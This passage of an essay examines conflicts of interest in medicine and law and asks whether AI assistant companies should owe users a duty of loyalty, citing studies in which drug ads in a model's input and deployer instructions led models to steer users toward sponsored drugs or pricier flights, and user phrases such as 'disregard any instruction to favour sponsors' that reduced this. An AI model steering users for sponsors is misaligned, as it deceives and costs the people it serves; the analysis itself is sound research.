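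The court used "fiduciary" in a narrow sense, to mean only that a doctor must disclose facts that matter to the patient's decision. Doctors may keep the financial interest, and they need not disclose one too small to matter. Moore could sue over the concealment, but he could not claim that the researchers had taken his property. Mehlman argues that Moore's lawyers should have claimed the profits from the cell line as the remedy for disloyalty.

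The court accepted that disclosure might distract patients from what their health requires, but thought the decision should still be theirs.

### Rules that disclose, cap or forbid

Legislatures, hospitals and professional bodies have written more specific rules.

| Rule | Type | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Referral notices in California and Minnesota | Disclose | Doctors must tell patients in writing if they have a financial interest in the business they are referring them to |
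| American Medical Association opinion on gifts | Cap | Doctors should refuse cash and accept only inexpensive items that directly benefit patients |
| Anti-Kickback Statute | Forbid | Nobody may pay or take anything of value for referrals or recommendations when a federal health programme covers the cost |
| Stark Law | Forbid | Doctors may not refer Medicare patients for certain services to a business in which they or close relatives have a financial interest |
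| Gift bans at some hospitals | Forbid | Staff must refuse even pens and lunches from drug companies |

Disclosure rules let doctors keep their financial interest. Minnesota's rules require the doctor to give notice of the interest before making a referral. California's law also requires the doctor to tell patients that they may go elsewhere. The Sunshine Act places a similar disclosure duty on companies that pay doctors.

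The Anti-Kickback Statute applies to both the payer and the recipient, and the payment can be a holiday or free equipment instead of cash. A payment can be a crime even if the drug prescribed was a good choice for the patient. But prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted knowingly and wilfully. *Health Law* (2003) gave the maximum penalty as five years in prison and a $25,000 fine. In 2018, Congress raised the maximum to ten years and $100,000.

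The Stark Law restricts self-referral, in which a doctor sends a patient to a business that the doctor profits from. For example, a doctor who owns part of a blood-testing laboratory may not refer Medicare patients there unless an exception applies, and the laboratory may not bill Medicare for tests that result from a forbidden referral. The government does not have to prove that anyone meant to profit or that the tests were unnecessary. This makes the law easier to enforce than the kickback statute, but it also means an honest doctor is more likely to break it by mistake.

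The American Medical Association is a professional body, so its opinions are ethical guidance, not law. Its opinion on gifts relies on a cap on their value. That approach makes sense only if small gifts have little influence on doctors, and the prescribing studies cast doubt on that assumption.

Some hospitals ban gifts of any size. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that the University of California, Davis forbids its medical staff to take meals, mugs or drug samples from sales representatives. But it also reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco could describe their institution's policies on conflicts of interest.

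### What happened when hospitals limited sales visits

In 2017, Larkin, Ang and colleagues published a study in the medical journal JAMA on how limits on drug companies' sales visits, which the industry calls "detailing", affect prescribing. The study covered more than 2,000 doctors at 19 academic medical centres in five states between 2006 and 2012, according to Psychiatric News' *Restrictions on Pharma Detailing Found to Impact Prescribing Patterns* (2017). All 19 centres had introduced such limits.

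The researchers compared these doctors' prescriptions before and after the limits began, then subtracted the change among about 24,600 similar doctors who were not subject to the policies. This removes the effect of anything that changed prescribing in both groups, such as a cheap generic coming onto the market.

According to Psychiatric News, a promoted drug's share of the prescriptions in its class fell by 1.67 percentage points (95% interval 1.18 to 2.18). The average share had been 19.3%, so promoted drugs lost about one prescription in twelve. An unpromoted drug's share rose by 0.84 points. The change was statistically significant in six of the eight drug classes, including antidepressants and drugs for high blood pressure.

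Stricter policies seem to have had more effect. Eleven centres restricted gifts, limited representatives' access to their buildings and set out how they would enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of these eleven, but at only one of the eight centres without all three measures. The study can't show which of the measures affected prescribing, because the centres introduced them in combination.

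The study also cannot prove that the policies caused the whole change, because the centres chose whether and when to adopt them. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* says the study demonstrated a direct causal link, but a centre that was restricting sales visits may also have been urging its doctors to prescribe generics. Comparing its doctors with those elsewhere would not remove that effect.

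The study did not measure whether patients fared better or worse. Co-author Michael Schoenbaum said the next step was to study patients' outcomes and the economic impact, according to NNLM, the US Network of the National Library of Medicine. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, found that doctors took up new drugs more slowly where such restrictions applied. Slower uptake saves money when the new drug is no better than the old one, but it harms patients when the new drug is a real improvement. The review also cites a study in which gift restrictions reduced the use of new drugs more than disclosure rules did.

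### How an opioid maker paid for a software alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made software for doctors to keep patients' records. According to Dorsey (2020), it supported itself through drug advertising instead of charging for the software. Such software includes clinical decision support, which RACmonitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company* describes as information selected for the doctor using data in the patient's record. It often appears as an alert while the doctor is treating the patient.

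According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. Ring (2020), in *US attorney announces $145M settlement in opioid case*, reported that court papers called the maker only "Pharma Co. X". In its sales pitch, Practice Fusion told the company that doctors would prescribe more extended-release opioids, giving the company a good return on its investment.

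The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. The alert departed from the guidelines of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Doctors using the software had no reason to think that a drug company's marketing staff had worked on the alert.

Practice Fusion had similar arrangements for thirteen other alerts. The government alleged that drug companies could choose which guidelines an alert relied on and which patients would trigger it, and that they sometimes drafted the wording. Between 2014 and 2019, doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped design. The Department of Justice did not say how many of those prescriptions the alerts caused.

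Prosecutors in Vermont charged Practice Fusion with violating the Anti-Kickback Statute and conspiring to violate it, in the first criminal case against a maker of health-records software. The company admitted the opioid scheme and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but do not pursue them if the company complies. It paid about $26 million in fines and forfeited proceeds, and up to $118.6 million more to settle civil claims. The civil settlement also covered allegations that it had lied to get its software certified, so not all of the $145 million was for kickbacks.

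The agreement allowed sponsored alerts only if an independent organisation approved each one before doctors could see it. It also required the company to publish documents about its conduct.

The Anti-Kickback Statute applied to Practice Fusion, which never treated a patient or signed a prescription, because the law also covers payments for recommending or arranging a purchase. Prosecutors could show who had paid and what the payment was meant to achieve, so they did not need to run a paired test on the alerts. The statute applied only because federal health programmes paid for some of the prescriptions. It does not cover travel sales, and an airline can legally pay a travel company for each $480 ticket the company sells.

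### Conflicts of interest that medicine accepts

Both federal laws have many exceptions. The most important ones in the kickback statute, called safe harbours, describe arrangements that the government will not treat as kickbacks. For example, a drug company can pay a doctor for genuine consulting work if a written contract sets a fee in line with the market rate. The Stark Law has a similar exception, and another that lets many doctors profit from tests done in their own practice.

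These exceptions are hard to avoid, because companies need doctors' help to develop drugs and patients benefit from having tests done on the spot. But they also leave room for influence, because a drug's maker can still pay a doctor a fair fee, such as $20,000, for giving talks about the drug.

The laws also do not cover the most common conflict in medicine, which comes from how doctors are ordinarily paid. A surgeon who earns $2,000 for an operation and $150 for advising against one has a reason to recommend surgery, even without a sponsor. Mehlman quotes the medical ethicist Haavi Morreim as saying that paying doctors for each service has long "rewarded excessive care".

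Insurers have tried to correct this by rewarding doctors for spending less, which creates the opposite conflict. In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), the US Supreme Court considered a health plan owned by its doctors, who shared a bonus if the plan made a profit. According to Mehlman, Cynthia Herdrich had an inflamed mass in her abdomen. Her doctor, Lori Pegram, had her wait eight days for an ultrasound at a facility staffed by the plan, more than 50 miles away, instead of ordering one at a local hospital. Herdrich's appendix burst during the wait.

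A jury awarded Herdrich $35,000 for malpractice. She also argued that the bonus breached the duty of loyalty that federal law imposes on those who manage employee benefits. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this claim, holding that the plan's doctors were not acting as fiduciaries under that law when they made decisions that involved both treatment and coverage.

The justices also worried that if giving doctors a reason to limit care amounted to disloyalty by itself, patients could sue most of the industry. Congress had promoted health plans of this kind for 27 years, and almost all of them gave doctors some incentive to limit care. The court added that these lawsuits would in practice become malpractice cases, since any doctor would reply that the decision was medically reasonable.

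Mehlman objects that loyalty differs from competence, because a doctor can provide care that meets the accepted standard while withholding something better to protect a bonus. Morreim thinks it naive to expect complete loyalty when insurers and the government have to control costs. *Against Fiduciary Utopianism* questions more broadly whether duties enforced by courts work well, even between doctors and patients, which supporters often cite as a success.

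Medical law and ethics are therefore a less complete model than their language of loyalty suggests. The rules strictly limit payments from outsiders for a recommendation, but they are much looser about the pay systems that hospitals and insurers depend on. A deployer that profits from selling its own products is more like the surgeon than Practice Fusion.

### Medical AI that drug advertising pays for

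Many American doctors now get answers to clinical questions from OpenEvidence, an AI tool that is free to verified physicians and earns money from drug companies. About 65% of US doctors used it in April 2026, in almost 27 million clinical encounters, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, which cites NBC News. The Miami Herald reports that the tool shows ads, many from drug companies, during the roughly five seconds a doctor waits for an answer. The newspaper also reports that studies have found the answers generally accurate.

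Such a tool can be funded without advertising. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports that Doximity, a network for doctors, also accepts targeted drug ads, while the reference service UpToDate does not. According to the same article, 73% of clinicians say AI influences their clinical decisions at least to some degree.

As of December 2026, no US rule appears to have been written specifically for medical AI funded by drug advertising, but general laws apply. Chambers' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2026* (2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration oversees prescription drug advertising, and that promotion can also break the Anti-Kickback Statute. A drug company that paid to change a tool's answers would be acting much as Pharma Co. X did. An ordinary ad beside the answer is harder to call a kickback, because the company is buying space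 rather than a recommendation.

The disclosure rules fit these tools poorly. The Sunshine Act covers payments to clinicians and teaching hospitals, so a drug company's spending on ads in an app would not normally appear in Open Payments. Regulators are updating their kickback guidance for other new ways of selling drugs. Orrick's *OIG Issues Special Advisory Bulletin on Direct-to-Consumer Drug Programs* (2026) describes a federal bulletin of 27 January on drug makers that sell directly to patients. The government also asked whether to create new safe harbours, but its questions were about those sales, not AI tools.

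An ad can change a model's advice even when nobody tells the model to favour the product. Researchers from Harvard and Mount Sinai tested this on 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using 33 clinical cases written by physicians. In each case, the model had to choose one of four drugs for a patient. In some trials, an ad for one of the drugs came just before the case. The ad was clearly labelled as paid and described the drug without asking the model to recommend it.

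The ad increased how often the models chose that drug, from 35% to 47.6% of answers, according to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026). The French article *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026) reports increases of more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models in the test showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it.

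The ads shifted the models' choice among acceptable drugs, much as lunches seem to do with doctors, but did not lead them to recommend unsuitable treatments or an unproven supplement. Only 29.9% of the answers mentioned the ad. When the models explained their reasoning, they repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments in answers where they chose the advertised drug, compared with 19.4% in the other answers.

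The researchers put the ad directly into the model's input and asked only one question per conversation. They used the model versions available in February 2026 and did not test whether the answers changed what any doctor prescribed. The result applies to a medical tool only if the ads are included in its model's input. A deployer can prevent this kind of influence by keeping them out, but the doctor will still have seen a drug ad seconds before reading the answer.

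## Should assistants owe their users a duty of loyalty?

American law often treats doctors and lawyers as fiduciaries, but it places no general duty of loyalty on the companies behind AI assistants. Several scholars argue that it should. Consumer law already requires companies to be honest about paid recommendations, and a bill introduced in Congress in August 2026 would make this requirement explicit for chatbots. A duty of loyalty would usually forbid an assistant from recommending a $480 flight over an equally good one at $420. Current law and the bill would both allow it if the assistant clearly labelled the recommendation as paid.

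### How a company could become a fiduciary

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a duty of loyalty. It starts from three features of the relationship between a company and its assistant's long-term users. The company has discretionary control over things that matter to users, because it decides how the assistant is trained, what it remembers and when it changes. Users are vulnerable because they cannot inspect any of this. They also come to rely on the assistant as they share more about themselves and build their routines around it.

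Lange argues that someone becomes a fiduciary through an undertaking, an express or implied promise to act in another person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. Control alone is not enough, since employers have a great deal of control over their employees' lives but are not their fiduciaries. A trustee makes this promise by accepting a recognised legal role, and an AI company makes it by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for the user and so invites the user's trust. Terms of service that deny any such promise would not necessarily cancel it, because courts applying fiduciary law have often disregarded disclaimers.

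Erickson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion more directly in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, arguing that a company that designs an assistant to behave like a human adviser takes on an adviser's responsibilities. If payday lenders have funded a platform, its assistant should say so when a user asks about small-business loans. If a conflict of interest would harm the user enough, the assistant could decline to answer and explain why.

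Lange derives four duties from fiduciary law. For a travel assistant that someone has used for a year, they would work roughly as follows.

| Duty | What it requires | For the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Do not put your own or a third party's interests above the user's | The $15 commission must not decide which flight it recommends |
| Care | Use informed judgment, and find out what you need to know | The company checks whether its assistant steers customers |
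| Good faith | Use your authority only for purposes the user could reasonably expect | The company does not turn a neutral adviser into a sales channel |
| Candour | Tell the user what they need to know to protect themselves | The company discloses its commissions at the start and when they change |

The duty of care would matter even to a company that did not want to steer anyone. Lange holds that a company breaches this duty if it fails to look for harm it could detect, whether or not it could have prevented that harm. On this view, a travel company could not defend itself by saying it had never tested its assistant.

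A company with a conflict of interest must eliminate it if possible. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict, so that it does not affect the company's judgment. If neither is possible, the company must stop the activity. The travel company could eliminate its conflict by charging every airline the same fee. It could neutralise the conflict by keeping commissions out of the prompt, the search ranking and the training, and by keeping sales figures away from the staff who work on them. If it could do neither, it would have to stop recommending flights and only list the fares.

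Lange is mainly concerned with companies that train assistants to keep people talking. That conflict is hard to counteract because the measure of engagement is closely tied to what the training rewards. Commissions should be easier to separate from the advice, a point Lange also makes about human financial advisers, whose commissions are distinct from what they tell clients.

What a company trains its assistant on also matters. If the travel company uses whether customers were later glad of their choice, the company's interests match theirs. Ratings given right after booking are a weaker guide. Relying on them is at first a question of competence, but it becomes one of loyalty if the company knows the ratings are misleading and does nothing because it would lose business by correcting for them. Training on revenue per booking creates a clear conflict of interest.

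Lange is less clear about how much profit-seeking the duty of loyalty allows. In one passage, the duty bars companies from acting on commercial factors only where doing so "exclusively trades user interests against developer interests". A travel company could nearly always get around that wording by pointing to some small advantage of the $480 flight, such as a better seat. But Lange also says that a conflicted judgment is a breach even when nobody is harmed, just as a trustee does wrong by investing trust money in their own venture even if the venture succeeds. The second standard is far stricter, and a law would have to choose between them.

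### What agency law would add

Long before AI, courts developed rules for people, such as brokers and buying agents, who act on behalf of someone else (the principal). Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that loyalty forbids these agents to take a material benefit from a transaction they carry out for the principal, help the other side in it, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for themselves or a third party. A human travel agent who worked for the customer and secretly kept the airline's $15 would break the rule against taking a material benefit.

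*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to buy an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys the $450 one because its company has a deal with that seller. The assistant seems helpful and harmless, since the user got the right item within budget, but a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai conclude that developers' usual goals of making models helpful, honest and harmless are not enough, and that developers should train assistants that act for users to be loyal to them within the law.

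Kolt gives a practical reason for a broad duty of loyalty. Users cannot foresee every way in which an assistant might act against them, and few would think to write "don't favour whoever pays you" before asking for a flight. A general duty makes such instructions unnecessary. Kolt also discusses "AI loyalty", a 2020 proposal by Anthony Aguirre and colleagues that AI systems should put users' interests ahead of other parties'.

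These rules do not automatically apply to software. An agency relationship begins when one person agrees to act for another under that person's control, and a program can't agree to anything in the legal sense. It also can't pay damages or go to prison. Riedl and Desai therefore treat agency law as a guide to good practice, and perhaps to how courts will one day assign liability.

### Who would owe the duty

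The duty would fall on companies, since an assistant has no money and no legal obligations. Often at least two companies are involved, and Lange assigns duties according to what each one controls. Whoever sets the training goals owes loyalty in setting them, whoever monitors and revises the assistant owes care and good faith in doing so, and companies that share control share the duties.

In the flight case, the travel company would be responsible for its system prompt and search ranking, and the developer for the model's training. Responsibility is harder to assign when the travel company instructs the model to steer customers and the model complies. The company wrote the instruction, but the developer decided how readily its model follows such instructions. Riedl and Desai point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models, as of February 2025, ranked platforms' and developers' instructions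 above users'. Developers can evidently make different choices, because in tests by Jiang and colleagues GPT-6.1 Sol mostly ignored an instruction to steer and Gemini 3.6 Flash usually followed it. On Lange's principle, a developer whose model will mislead customers on request has some responsibility for the result.

Lange does not settle whether the developer, the person running the model or nobody would owe a duty of loyalty when a model is open-weight. Anyone can download such a model, change it and run it on their own computer, and the original developer then has no control over what it does.

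### Applying the test to three assistants

Lange names three factors that show how strong an undertaking is: what the company built the assistant for, how much personal information and customisation it invites, and how long the company expects people to keep using the assistant. Once an assistant crosses the threshold, all four duties apply, and they become stricter as the factors get stronger.

| | General assistant used for months | Shop's assistant used once | Medical or financial adviser |
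|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help of many kinds, including advice | Selling the shop's goods | Sensitive advice |
| What the user shares | Instructions, plans, personal history | A shoe size and a budget | Symptoms, debts, savings |
| Expected use | Months or years | One purchase | One question or many |
| Does a duty arise? | Yes | Probably not | Yes with continued use, unclear for one question |

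Lange says that a general-purpose assistant used for months meets all three factors in ordinary use. ChatGPT would therefore qualify for many of its regular users. The shop's assistant would not, which matches the common view that a shop may sell its own shoes. Consumer law would still protect the customer if the assistant lied about the shoes.

The third case shows a weakness in the test. People most need to trust an adviser when the stakes are high, and that can happen in a single conversation. A doctor owes duties to a patient from the first appointment. Someone who asks a medical assistant one question about stopping an antibiotic is at least as vulnerable as someone who has used a writing assistant for a year, but Lange's third factor would give more weight to the year of drafting emails. Lange says that sensitive advice invites reliance in a way that a single-session tool does not,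 so a court could give the first factor more weight. A tool such as OpenEvidence complicates the test further because the user is a doctor and the person at risk is a patient who never sees the tool.

Lange's test would probably not cover the travel site's assistant, because a customer may use it once a year and tell it nothing but dates and cities. Yet the assistant has exactly the kind of conflict that loyalty is meant to control. Erickson's test would cover it if the company had designed it to seem like a personal adviser. Agency law offers the simplest basis for a duty, because a human agent owes loyalty even for a single purchase. Riedl and Desai accept that a seller's own assistant may decline to discuss a competitor's product, but they object when a platform offers an agent to help a user shop and secretly tells it to prefer certain sellers. By that reasoning, the travel assistant's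 duty would depend on whether the site presents it as the customer's helper or as the company's salesperson.

### Can a company be loyal to users and shareholders?

In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries" towards the people whose data they hold. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen published a well-known criticism in 2019. They argued that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a business funded by advertising makes money by using its users' attention and data, so a director who put either group first could be failing the other. According to Lange, they also objected that courts could not enforce such duties at the scale of a large platform, and that calling platforms fiduciaries might prevent stronger measures, such as breaking them up.

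The legal part of the shareholder objection has a fairly good answer. Directors must pursue profit within the law, so a statutory duty to users would limit what they may do for shareholders, just as safety rules do. Erickson notes that law firms and medical practices are also businesses, and they operate under fiduciary duties.

The economic half is harder to answer. A law firm's clients pay its fees, whereas advertisers pay for a free assistant. A duty would not remove the company's reason to favour advertisers, and the company would know far better than any court whether it had done so. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Pegram*. It declined to treat a health plan's bonus for limiting care as disloyalty, partly because patients could then have sued most of the industry. If merely having a conflict were a breach, as Lange's stricter passages suggest, users could sue the company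 behind almost any assistant that carries ads.

Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants that people come to rely on, not digital platforms in general, and says it would work alongside regulation and competition law. Lange also concedes that companies might adopt the recommended committees and audits, announce that they had complied, and leave the conflict unchanged.

Free, ad-supported assistants could still exist under a duty of loyalty. Lange allows companies to make a profit and consider commercial factors. An ad in a separate box could be compatible with loyalty if its income never affects the answer, but a company that trained its model to produce conversations that attract more ads would breach the duty.

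### Tools, costs and a user's best interest

Erickson argues that a duty of loyalty would bind the companies that design and deploy an assistant. That is enough to answer critics who would say that a chatbot is a tool, and that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. A pension fund manager is a fiduciary even when using trading software, which is not one. Erickson also argues that a chatbot, unlike a hammer, presents itself as an adviser and adapts to its user's psychology.

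Erickson's answer on cost is weaker. Erickson argues that law firms and doctors bear the cost of fiduciary duties, and that the AI industry has plenty of money. But a lawyer can recover the cost through an hourly fee, while a free assistant may earn very little from a conversation. Large developers could afford independent reviews and records of every decision that affects users. A small shop or charity with a chatbot on its website might drop the chatbot rather than pay for them. Limiting the duty to assistants that people rely on would spare most of these small organizations. Lange would also require large companies to let independent reviewers check any claim that monitoring is too expensive. The reviewers could see the company's cost estimates and publish what they found.

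Another worry is that a loyal assistant would be paternalistic. An assistant that puts the user's best interest first might refuse to recommend a vape. Erickson thinks it should generally give such information, perhaps with a warning, and refuse only egregious requests. Where to draw the line would depend partly on how severe and likely the harm is, and whether it falls on other people.

Lange's duty of good faith goes further, protecting users even from developers who mean well. Suppose a developer decides that people would be better off if its assistant challenged them more. It announces the change in advance and goes ahead despite expecting to lose business, overriding settings that some users had chosen. The motive isn't greed, but Lange considers the change a breach because users never authorised the developer to impose its view of what is good for them. In Riedl and Desai's shopping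 version, the customer pays more because of the developer's values rather than a sponsor's commission. The assistant passes over the cheapest phonograph because another seller has promised to oppose cruelty to animals.

The two fiduciary proposals differ on how readily assistants should intervene in users' choices. Erickson wants assistants to consider a user's health and well-being as a whole and to push back gently against bad impulses. Under Lange's account, a developer would need a strong justification to add such behaviour to an existing assistant, and should consider leaving the choice to users.

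"Best interest" is also vague. Erickson accepts that its meaning varies between cultures and leaves open how to reconcile those differences with universal rights. For product recommendations, though, a court would seldom need to decide what is best for someone. It could ask whether the assistant would have recommended the same flight without the commission. Fiduciary law focuses on the adviser's reasons for a choice, which are easier to define than the ideal choice, even if the evidence is hard to get.

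One way to deal with the missing evidence is the rebuttable presumption of disloyalty that Kolt describes, which would require an assistant to explain how its actions serve the user. An outsider can't see the travel company's contracts or run a paired test on its sponsors, but the company can do both. Under this rule, a customer would need to show only that the assistant recommended a more expensive flight on which the company earned more. The company would then have to produce its tests and records. Honest companies would bear some of this burden too, because a $480 flight is sometimes the better choice.

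### The case for relying on consumer law

The rival view is that consumer law already deals with the real wrong, deception. Customers have always bought from sellers who earn more on some products than on others. If they know who is paying, they can ignore the advice, compare prices or use another assistant. A disclosure rule is also easier for a company to follow and for a regulator to enforce than an open-ended duty of loyalty. Lange mentions Easterbrook and Fischel's related theory that fiduciary duties are only the contract terms the parties would have agreed to had they bargained. If so, a company and its users should be free to agree to something else, such as a free service in return for sponsored advice.

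The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, has applied that ban to paid rankings. LendEDU ran a website that compared loans and insurance and called its rankings "objective" and "unbiased". According to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), LendEDU sold companies higher positions and more stars, and added or removed companies based on payment. Its staff, or their friends and relatives, had also written or made up 90% of LendEDU's 126 reviews on the review site Trustpilot.

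LendEDU settled the case for $350,000. The final order, as the FTC describes it, forbids the company from misrepresenting how objective its rankings are or how payment affects them. The terms published for comment also required LendEDU to disclose the influence of payment. Under those terms, LendEDU could still sell places in its rankings, including first place, provided that it told its readers.

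The order binds only LendEDU, but the same reasoning applies to an assistant that calls its advice independent while taking commissions. An assistant that says "I'd take the $480 flight" doesn't explicitly claim to be independent. The FTC could still argue that people understand a recommendation as an honest opinion, and that leaving out the commission misleads them. A labelled recommendation would be much harder to challenge. To prove a practice unfair, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and a customer who saw the label could have chosen the other flight.

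Consumers of financial products have somewhat stronger protection. The law that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces also bans "abusive" practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in the consumer's interests. This ban is the closest that general US consumer law comes to a duty of loyalty. A label might not be a complete defence against it. In 2024 the bureau issued a circular on steering by digital intermediaries, such as websites that compare loans.

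The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with the 66 other guidance documents listed in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). Its general reason was that its policy is now not to issue guidance. It promised to review whether to reinstate some of the documents, and NCLC notes that it did not question their content or conclusions. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have reinstated the circular. The ban on abusive practices remains, so a borrower's lawyer can still make the same argument, but without the bureau's current support.

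European Union law addresses paid placement more directly. Since a 2019 amendment, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has required companies that show consumers search results to clearly disclose advertisements and payments for a higher ranking. A higher commission per sale can count as such a payment if it leads to a higher position. Sites where consumers can search the offers of different sellers must also explain the main factors that determine the ranking. The directive defines ranking as the prominence a company gives to products, whatever technology it uses, so the definition should cover an assistant's list of flights. It is less clear whether a single recommendation during a conversation counts as a search result. Like the American rules, these provisions mostly require disclosure, so companies can still sell the top place.

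### Bills on advertising in chatbots

On 25 August 2026, Representative Seth Magaziner introduced the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. It would require companies that run chatbots or AI search features with more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose when a commercial arrangement influences an answer, even if the user had not asked about products. The requirement would cover payments to leave out a competitor, and prompts, search sources or training data that a sponsor supplied or funded.

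The disclosure would have to be in plain language, be visible without scrolling, and appear with or before the paid content. It would also have to name the kind of relationship and stay attached if the user saved or shared the conversation. Companies would have to let users ask whether payment had affected any answer, and could not instruct an assistant to deny it. They would have to keep an up-to-date register of their arrangements, though only an internal one.

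The bill would give customers a reason to sue. An injured customer could claim their actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and a court could triple the award if the company had acted knowingly. Suppose a travel site earned $15,000 in hidden commissions on sales to 1,000 customers, who each overpaid by $60. It could owe them up to $1 million, or $3 million if it had acted knowingly.

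The office of Rep. Seth Magaziner argues in *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026) that the bill extends to AI a principle that already applies to television, radio, print and social media. It cites a study in which "almost all" models favoured sponsored flights over cheaper ones. If this is the study by Wu and colleagues, "almost all" is a slight overstatement, since 18 of the 23 models favoured the sponsored flights more than half the time.

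The bill has two gaps that could matter for steering. It defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange that influences the answer, so a company could avoid disclosing a commission by claiming that the commission had no influence. Companies would still have to disclose affiliate links and referral codes in every case. The definition also requires an exchange with another party, so it would probably not cover an airline whose assistant favours the airline's own flights.

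One clause of the House bill might require more than labels, because it would ban companies from presenting sponsored content as "the product of organic AI reasoning" when it is not. An assistant that labelled the $480 flight as sponsored but invented reasons for preferring it might break this rule. But the bill would not stop a company from recommending the worse flight if it disclosed that the airline had paid for the recommendation.

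Other proposals in Congress mostly concern particular groups of users. The CHATBOT Act, from two Republican and two Democratic senators, would ban companies from using minors' personal data for targeted advertising, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026). The Youth AI Privacy Act would go further and ban chatbots from showing minors any ads, according to the Office of Sen. Markey.

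The Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026, which Senators Mark Kelly and Jim Justice introduced in July, is more relevant to medical and financial advice. It would require a chatbot to recognise when someone wants personal guidance on a "high-stakes decision", such as stopping a medicine or moving retirement savings. The chatbot would then have to say that it is not a licensed professional and that the user should check its answer with someone suitable before acting. Despite the bill's name, these rules would protect users of all ages. Each knowing or reckless violation could cost a company up to $50,000.

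The bill's consumer protections do not mention ads or commissions, but they would limit companies' use of conversations about high-stakes decisions to purposes such as providing the service and preventing fraud. A company therefore probably could not use what someone said about their retirement savings to choose an ad for them. The required notice works against a duty of loyalty in one respect, because a company that tells users its assistant is not a professional adviser can argue that it never undertook to act as one.

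None of these bills was law as of December 2026. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. At the state level, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and tracks advertising restrictions among their provisions.

### What a label would not excuse

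Suppose a travel site presents its assistant as the customer's own adviser, so a duty of loyalty would apply. The table compares how that duty and American deception law would probably treat the same conduct.

| What the assistant does | Deception law | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Calls its advice unbiased and hides the commission | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Gives independent advice, with a labelled ad in a separate box | Allows it | Probably allows it |
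| Recommends the worse or more expensive flight, labelled "sponsored" | Usually allows it | Forbids it without the customer's real consent |
| Compares only airlines that pay the site, and says so | Usually allows it | Depends on whether the customer agreed to a limited search |
| Lets the commission decide between equal flights, and says so | Usually allows it | Strictly forbids keeping the $15 without consent |

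The third row matters most in practice, because more than half the shoppers in the bookshop experiment chose a sponsored book despite a label and a warning. A company could fully comply with deception law and still steer a large share of its customers toward sponsored products.

The last row shows how strict a duty of loyalty can be. Traditional fiduciary law bars the agent from profiting even when the customer loses nothing, because it is very hard to tell afterwards whether the flights were equal.

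The effect of a duty of loyalty would depend almost entirely on what counts as consent, because fiduciary law generally lets an agent profit if the principal agrees. If ticking a box when opening an account counted, the duty would add little to a disclosure rule. Lange's discussion of flattery suggests that it should not count, because people forget a warning they read at sign-up or assume that it doesn't apply to their current conversation. A stricter rule would require consent to the particular recommendation. The assistant would have to say that the $420 flight suits the customer just as well and that the site earns $15 on the $480 one, then ask which to book. Few customers would pick the $480 flight after reading that, so the site would have little reason to recommend it.

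## Ways to prevent steering

No American law yet requires travel sites to ask for that kind of consent, so preventing steering depends mostly on what users, deployers and developers choose to do. A single sentence from the user can greatly reduce steering. When Maier and colleagues added one to the flight request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-weight models. But few users have a reason to add such a sentence, and it can't restore a flight that the site's search has already dropped.

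### What users can ask for

Maier and colleagues tried four additions to the user's message, none longer than thirty tokens. They did not change the system prompt, which still included the deployer's request to favour sponsors.

| What the user adds | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser instead of the booking site's assistant | 20.1% | 16.5% |
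| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last addition brought the rate down to 1% or less in eleven of the twelve models. In the other, IBM's granite-4.0-micro, the rate fell from 48% to 8%. Asking for an independent adviser was the least reliable approach and had no effect on two of the models. Maier and colleagues suggest that some models treat the request as role play and keep following the deployer's instruction.

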